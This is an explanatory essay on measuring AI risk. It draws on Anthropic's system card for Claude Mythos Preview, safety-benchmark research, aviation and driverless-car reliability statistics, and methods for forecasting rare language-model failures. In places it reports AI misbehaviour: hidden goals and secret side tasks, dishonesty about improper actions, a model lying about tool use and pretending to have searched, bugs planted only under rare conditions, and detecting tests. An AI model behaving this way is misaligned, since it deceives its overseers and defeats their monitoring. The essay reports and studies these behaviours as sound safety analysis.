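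The "very low" rating depends on whether the assessment would have caught a model with hidden goals. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that current assessments aren't critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely, even before testing, to cause a catastrophe. If that is right, the low rating depends less on the assessment than on the limits of what such models can do, and more capable models will have fewer of those limits.

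### Why risk rose as behaviour improved

Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide. Such a guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and can follow them to the most remote and dangerous places.

According to the system card, greater capability raises risk in three ways. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly, especially if it is very good at hacking. It often chooses methods that ordinary users would find hard to follow, so casual supervision catches less. It is also more useful when working alone with more access, which tempts people to watch it less closely.

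Part of the added danger therefore depends on how a company chooses to use its model, since it can limit even a very capable one to low-risk work. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but let its own staff use it for riskier work, and the risk rating covers that internal use.

If a new model attempted harmful acts half as often as the old one, but its attempts succeeded three times as often and each success did twice as much harm, the expected harm would triple (0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3).

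| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per million tasks | 2 | 1 | × ½ |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 10% | 30% | × 3 |
| Harm per success (in arbitrary units) | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| Expected harm per million tasks | 0.2 | 0.6 | × 3 |

The new model is better aligned, but its expected harm is three times that of the old model. Expected harm would have stayed the same only if attempts had fallen to a sixth of their old rate. Wider use would multiply the total further.

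Anthropic concludes that maintaining its safeguards as capabilities grow is not enough, and that "we must accelerate our progress on risk mitigations". Suppose every generation of models brings the same increases in success and harm as in the example. If the rate of attempts stays the same, expected harm rises sixfold with each generation. If attempts keep halving, it still triples each time and is 27 times as high after three generations. Progress at the old pace would therefore not stop the risk from growing, although better monitoring could offset part of the increase by reducing the share of attempts that succeed.

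Anthropic said it saw an achievable path to significant improvement, but three days after publication it narrowed this claim to failures similar to those it had already found in Mythos Preview. It hasn't made the same claim about new kinds of misalignment that might appear in later models.

Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought they posed no significant danger at this level of capability, but that they showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". One error gave the scoring software access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 per cent of the episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error from automated scores. Training may therefore have rewarded reasoning that looked good over reasoning that revealed what the model was doing. That would make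 any monitor that reads the reasoning less reliable, and Anthropic doesn't know how large the effect was.

A new safety check also fell short. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the alignment of an early version before giving staff wide access to it. The company says this review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model. Long sessions of real work were hard to imitate, and the worst behaviour was too rare to appear in a short trial.

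Anthropic's risk rating rose again later in 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The two models matched or beat Mythos 5, an earlier release, across Anthropic's own tests of hacking ability. A rating can rise because a model behaves worse, because it can do more or because its developer trusts the evidence less. Anthropic gave the third reason, so the higher rating does not show whether later models kept, lost or extended the alignment gains of April.

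### The missing common unit

None of these figures shows whether alignment improved faster than capabilities between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Misuse succeeded less than half as often with Mythos Preview, and the model completed a network attack that no other model had completed, but there is no common scale for comparing these changes. Even on a single test, the size of a change depends on how it is measured. For example, the rise in secret side tasks from about zero to 3.8 per cent is very large as a ratio but less than four percentage points.

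Researchers could at least compare trends if safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how safely models behave, measured something separate from capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks whether they do. It combines the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capabilities score, weighted to capture as much of the variation among the models as possible, about 71 per cent. It then compares how this score ranks the models with how each safety benchmark ranks them. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are the same, and −100 per cent means they are reversed.

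| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around a model's refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |
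| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Alignment will always seem to keep pace with capability on such benchmarks, because they measure much the same thing as capability tests. But more capable models were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge useful for weapons, so anyone who looked only at those measures would conclude that safety was falling behind.

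An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that capable models will probably improve on such measures anyway, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that increasing model size alone won't solve.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and later research has also found that safety benchmarks often disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for the same kind of safety, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models differently. The format of a benchmark's questions and scoring predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject did. Companies often report only one bias result for a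 new model, the accuracy score on a popular test called BBQ, but that score agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not necessarily mean the tests are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several separate parts.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Across only seven models, those that scored higher on one benchmark seemed to score lower on another (a correlation of −0.64), but the pattern disappeared across all 18 (+0.02). On one of the benchmarks, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models with valid results. After an adjustment for general knowledge, none of the three safety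 scores was detectably related to how well models completed ordinary agent tasks, so these benchmarks may be less prone to safetywashing than many of those from 2024.

Some risks also seem to grow with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmarks' creators independently reported preliminary evidence that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Depending on the scale it chose, a developer could truthfully report that alignment was ahead of capabilities, level with them or behind.

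Expected harm would be a natural common unit for comparing a drop in attempts with a rise in their success rate, because each changes it by a definite factor. Using it requires knowing the rates of attempt and success, but for the acts that worried Anthropic most, the company had only descriptions such as "moderate" and "weak".

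## Aircraft and driverless cars, where the required failure rate is a number

Aviation regulators put numbers on the kind of judgement that Anthropic could express only as "moderate" or "weak". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a manufacturer to list the ways an aircraft's systems could endanger it, sort them by the harm each would do, and show that the worst are rare enough. Engineers call each item on the list a failure condition. One example is the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of faults causes it.

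The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five severity classes, from failures with no effect on safety to catastrophic ones. European guidance uses the same scale, and its limit for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours, according to the training company Sofema Aviation (2024). The last column of the table shows how often one failure condition would occur in 100 million flight hours, roughly what 1,000 airliners fly in 30 years, if it occurred exactly at the limit.

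| Class | Possible effect | Permitted frequency | Limit per flight hour | Failures in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | May exceed 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
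| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

Each step from major to catastrophic makes the limit 100 times stricter. The reasoning behind the inverse relation is that if each step also means about 100 times as much harm, the expected harm per hour stays the same. This is only roughly true, because a crash that kills two people and one that kills 500 fall in the same class.

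The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing up an overall target. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. If 100 different failure conditions could cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of that, or one in a billion. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older version of the European guidance, states that the number 100 is an arbitrary assumption. The FAA first attached numbers to its terms in 1982 because designers were giving aircraft more and more safety-critical systems, and it wanted to make sure that this would not raise the chance of a crash. To meet the same overall target, an aircraft with 1,000 dangerous failure conditions would need a limit of one in 10 billion for each.

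### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system goes through n trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

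p ≈ 3 / n.

A thousand trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000. A single failure would raise the time needed to about 4.7 billion hours. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more hours, while showing a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many.

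Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 by asking what an observer should believe after watching a system run. An observer who knew nothing beforehand and has seen t hours without a failure should give even odds on another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another million is only about 1 in 1,000. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, the observer must have had good reason to expect them before the test began.

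In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether cleverer methods could shorten the test, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They first considered models that track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and use the trend to predict the rate after further repairs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet an aviation-style requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

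Common bugs appear early in testing and the rare ones remain, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

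Another possible shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the computer follow the majority. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

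A long test might not reveal that two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failure. Engineers who assumed independence would estimate the joint rate at about one in 10 billion hours, which is about a thousand times too low. Measuring the true rate would require a test long enough to observe joint failures, which they were trying to avoid.

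Both papers conclude that testing alone cannot establish such reliability for complex software. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement to a level that tests can reach or giving up on experimental proof, and found neither appealing. Aviation has largely taken the second option for software.

### What aviation does instead

Designers must assume that any part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. If a maker can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one, so two pumps that share a power supply don't count as backups for each other.

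For physical parts, redundancy avoids the need for 3 billion hours of testing. Suppose two independent channels each fail on average once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can show this for each channel with 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies running on a test bench would accumulate in about four months. The chance that both channels fail in the same hour is then 1 in 10 billion. The FAA adds other defences, such as warnings to the crew, ways to check a component's condition and extra safety margins, because one technique is seldom enough.

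Engineers can also analyse a simple system more completely, which helps. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend keeping the number of interacting components low enough for an accurate reliability model. Littlewood and Strigini also favour small changes to trusted designs and separate, simple units for safety-critical functions. In 1993 they noted that the industry was moving away from this approach, with plans to put all of an aircraft's software into a few large computers.

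Software is harder to protect with backups. It doesn't wear out, and its errors are there from the start, so a backup computer running the same program has the same errors, as would another copy of an AI model. The one-in-a-billion requirement that Littlewood and Strigini examined didn't cover software faults. For those, regulators instead accept evidence about how the developer wrote and checked the software. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

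The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. It gives each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A software needs the most thorough checks. For example, developers must show by testing that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself. The levels do not correspond to failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

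Aircraft then build up a record in service. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 15 million hours a year. Confirming the overall target of one accident per 10 million hours requires about 30 million hours without an accident, which this fleet would log in two years. Confirming the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition would take the same fleet 200 years, longer than even a very successful airliner stays in service.

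### The Boeing 737 MAX and the case against process

Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice does not prove a good result. In their paraphrase, DO-178B demands a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove such a low probability, accepts "some other, insufficient method of certification". If a development method has succeeded in all of its first n projects, someone with no other information should put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, so the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

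The Boeing 737 MAX is a severe test of the method. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had developed the MAX from earlier 737s and added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not recover.

Boeing had rated such a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The rule against catastrophic single failures therefore did not stop the company from relying on one sensor. The software did what its specification required, so checking the code against the specification would not have revealed the danger. Starting from a trusted aircraft did not help either, because the new engines changed how it handled, which led Boeing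 to add the software.

Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service when regulators grounded them, and none had carried passengers for as long as two years. Even if 400 had flown 12 hours a day for two years, the fleet would have logged only about 3.5 million hours. Two catastrophic failures in that time is more than 500 times the permitted rate. The original mistake concerned the required level of safety as much as the achieved one, because Boeing underrated the severity of the failure and so set itself a lower standard. Evidence that met that standard did not show that the aircraft was safe enough.

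Defenders of the process can point out that Boeing applied it badly, since a correct severity rating would have ruled out the single sensor. Boeing's fix made the software compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. Aviation's wider record is also very good. From February 2009 until January 2025, US airlines flew well over 200 million hours without a passenger airliner crash that killed more than one person. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such crashes from any cause was below about one in 67 million hours, compared with a target of one in 10 million for aircraft systems alone.

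That is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works, including pilots, maintenance and investigations as well as software standards. But most of those hours come from established types of aircraft, so they are weaker evidence about a new design in its first two years. They also don't show which practices make flying safer. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject and found that people were citing their work to defend DO-178B. These defenders argued that if nobody can demonstrate one failure in a billion hours, regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that regulators still need to know which practices make accidents rarer, and that the industry had collected little evidence on this. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

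They also argued that careful development makes it more likely that software has no dangerous faults at all, but does not show how often the software will fail if a fault remains, which is what regulators need to know. The MAX fits this description, since its software was harmless until a false sensor reading made it deadly. Congress responded to the crashes with a law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows it by putting more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

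### How many miles a driverless car needs

For driverless cars, the usual standard is the safety of human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving, a much looser standard than aviation's.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they met it. With 95 per cent confidence and no deaths at all, the 3/n rule gives

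n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Less serious outcomes are easier to assess because they are more common. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. For reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without one would be enough.

Any fleet that drives far enough is likely to cause some deaths. Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes longer than showing that they are no worse. Suppose driverless cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and driverless cars about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by six or seven either way by chance, so the difference of 11 is only just enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars are safer. A study of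 that size would have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. For an 80 per cent chance, the cars would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 about 500 years. If the improvement were 5 per cent, they would need to drive 215 billion miles.

Google's driverless-car project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and pilot schemes, and regulations that would change as evidence came in.

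### What Waymo's 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Most of its evidence has come from carrying paying passengers, so the public shared the risk while the company collected it. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

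| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Death alone | Not given separately | Not given separately | Too few miles to compare |

Waymo has met the human standard for injuries of any kind. The result is far outside what chance could explain, and it holds in each of the five areas where the company reports data. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, but it depends on only three Waymo crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent of the human rate.

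Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, and a car no safer than a human driver would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none. By the 3/n rule, the absence of serious crashes shows only that Waymo's rate is below 0.35 per million miles, a limit above the human rate of 0.22.

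Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. Even with no deaths in crashes involving its cars, Waymo would have been almost 4 million miles, or about a week's driving, short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million at the end of June. A single death would raise the threshold to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

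The improvement also varies with the type of crash. Waymo cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. They had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

Waymo stands to gain from these results, but it publishes the underlying data, and the method went through peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addressed this by finding that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, nearly the same improvement as over all cars.

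The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of Waymo's cities gets much snow. The comparison also combines every version of the software, so good results from older versions could hide a deterioration in the newest. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so it drove about 50 million in the next three months. Over that distance, software no safer than a human driver would cause about ten serious crashes, and Waymo would soon notice. But software twice as dangerous as the older versions would cause, on average, about one serious crash instead of half of one, a difference too small to detect. Waymo therefore relies on a separate safety case, with tests of each version before release, rather than on these figures to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

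### Applying this to AI models

AI developers can set the required failure rate according to how severe a failure would be, as aviation does, and estimate the actual rate from use, as Waymo has. If a chatbot completes 100 million sessions without a serious failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3 in 100 million, much lower than most laboratory tests could show.

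Wider use does not shorten the wait for adequate evidence, though. It supplies more trials but also lowers the failure rate the developer has to demonstrate, and the two effects cancel out. If people will tolerate B serious failures a year, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3/B years without a failure, however many people use it. That is three years for a limit of one failure a year and 300 years for a limit of one a century.

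Few AI models stay in service for three years, because developers often retrain and replace them, and each new version may behave differently. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even repairing one bug can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one might be, so engineers regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining is a much larger change, which can alter a model's behaviour everywhere at once. If a developer replaces its model every four months and treats each version as new, a perfect record in service can never show that a version causes fewer than nine serious failures a year.

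Treating each version as entirely new is probably too strict. Anthropic used evidence from earlier models to judge Mythos Preview, and the similarities between versions must provide some evidence about the new one. But there is no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are, or to decide how much confidence in one should carry over to the other. Researchers have started to work on this for cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list in December 2025, describes calculations that combine miles driven with engineers' prior confidence and allow for later changes to the car or its use, though even with these, strong claims remain hard to prove.

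A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when failures are hard to see. People notice when an airliner crashes, but if a model plants a subtle security hole, its developer may not notice.

Aviation's numbers also depend on a reasonably complete list of what can go wrong. The list for an aircraft is long but limited, because each system has a defined job and the FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events it considers. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of a general-purpose AI model, and users keep finding new tasks for the model that bring new ways to do harm, so regulators can't set a permitted rate for every failure in advance. The FAA has a similar difficulty with emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations differ too much to calculate meaningful probabilities. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a failure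 probability.

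## Forecasting rare failures as deployment grows

The required failure rate is the tolerated number of failures divided by the amount of use, so a model that gets a thousand times as much use must fail at a thousandth of the rate. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found dishonesty about improper actions in fewer than one completion in 500,000. The table shows what to expect from a behaviour that occurs in exactly one completion in 500,000.

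| Completions | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1 million | 2 | 14% |
| 1.5 million | 3 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 2,000 | Practically zero |

A developer that tested 10,000 completions would probably see no failures, but could still face 2,000 in the first billion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people send language models billions of queries a day, so the last row could describe a single day.

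Larger tests soon become too expensive. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million answers. Measuring the rate in the table as precisely would take 50 million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to forecast rare failures from much smaller tests.

### Extending a trend from the worst queries

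A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer hundreds of times and then a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test submits each query once and records a pass or a fail. The elicitation probability gives more information, because it distinguishes a query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer from one with a 1 in a billion chance, though both would almost always pass the test.

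Many requests that a model appears to handle safely still have some chance of producing a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When given 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries. Suppose 999 queries each have a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one has a 1 in 10 chance. Asking each once gives about a 10 per cent chance of harm, nearly all of it from the last query. As more people use a model, they send it more varied queries, and the highest chance of harm from any single query rises. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces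 a harmful answer) among n queries.

To do so, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, for a score that rises with the elicitation probability p:

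score = −log(−log p).

If the assumption holds, the score of the worst query rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The researchers estimate p for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries and take the ten highest scores. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it to the size of the deployment.

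This means that −log p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. In the invented example below, the worst of 100 test queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third with each further tenfold increase.

| Queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query | Basis |
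|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | −1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 test queries once, every answer would probably have been safe. But based on the trend, at least one of a million users is likely to find a query that gets an unsafe answer about once in 15 attempts.

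### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers used small subsets of these to forecast the risk in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. The longest forecasts extrapolated to about 1,000 times as many queries.

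Of all the worst-query forecasts, 72 per cent were accurate to within a factor of ten. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the other 28 per cent must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be that far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest.

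Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. When at least one query in the larger set was more likely than not to succeed, but none in the test was, the forecast gave the right warning 75 per cent of the time. They also tried 100,000 sets of standing instructions on multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do.

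Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries would need only "slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line fitted to ten points across six powers of ten, twice the distance they tested. The method also needs a smooth trend. A model like the one Anthropic trained to plant bugs only in rare conditions might have an elicitation probability near zero on every test query and near one when those conditions arose, so the failure could not be predicted from the ten highest scores.

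Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model's whole answers are harmful, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model would take. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers often, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives an answer once in 10 attempts, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it, the estimated rate for the original is 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals. The long-range forecasts remain largely untested, because there were only about twice as many unseen queries as test queries.

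Outsiders without that access can estimate the rate of a rare event by breaking it into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the combined rate is 1 in 100. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce very long, rambling answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they used artificial strings of words as prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

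### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI brings its testing closer to real use by replaying past conversations with a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, delete the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another AI model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which OpenAI can check after release by measuring the same share in real traffic.

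The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
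| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts over several releases were off by a median factor of 1.5. The error was much larger for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong.

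Replay was best at predicting large changes. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused problems before, was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay's overall score was no better than that of assuming the new model would behave like the old one. Williams and colleagues report this result, along with two errors of their own that had made the method look better than it was.

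Replayed conversations also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, against at least 98.9 per cent for each set of traditional tests. Outsiders can also make forecasts from public data, though less accurately. Forecasts from 100,000 public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's recent private data.

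OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 500,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations.

### Where simple multiplication fails

Multiplying a failure rate by the amount of use gives the average number of failures, but not how they are spread over time. Suppose 10,000 companies each use a copy of the same model to handle payments, and each copy fails on one day in 10,000. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day. If they all come from a shared flaw, such as misreading an unusual date, all 10,000 copies fail on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a banking system that can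 absorb one failure a day may not survive 10,000 in one day.

Copies of a model share systematic flaws. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school-level maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of a small OpenAI model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over many attempts filtered out the random errors but left the systematic ones, so adding more copies would not correct them.

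Using models from several companies improves reliability less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve models in which a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of the models' agreement is excessive depends on how much researchers would expect from independent models. But joint failures matter for safety whatever their cause. A company that has one copy of a model check another's work can't multiply the two copies' error rates to get the chance that both miss a problem.

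The failure rate can also change as use spreads. Suppose a model used only in offices fails once in a million uses there, but would fail once in a thousand in hospitals. If 1 per cent of its use moves to hospitals, the overall rate rises elevenfold. Changes in traffic caused fairly small errors in OpenAI's study, at most a factor of about 2.5, but the models in it were similar and did similar jobs. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about a model that suddenly offers users something new.

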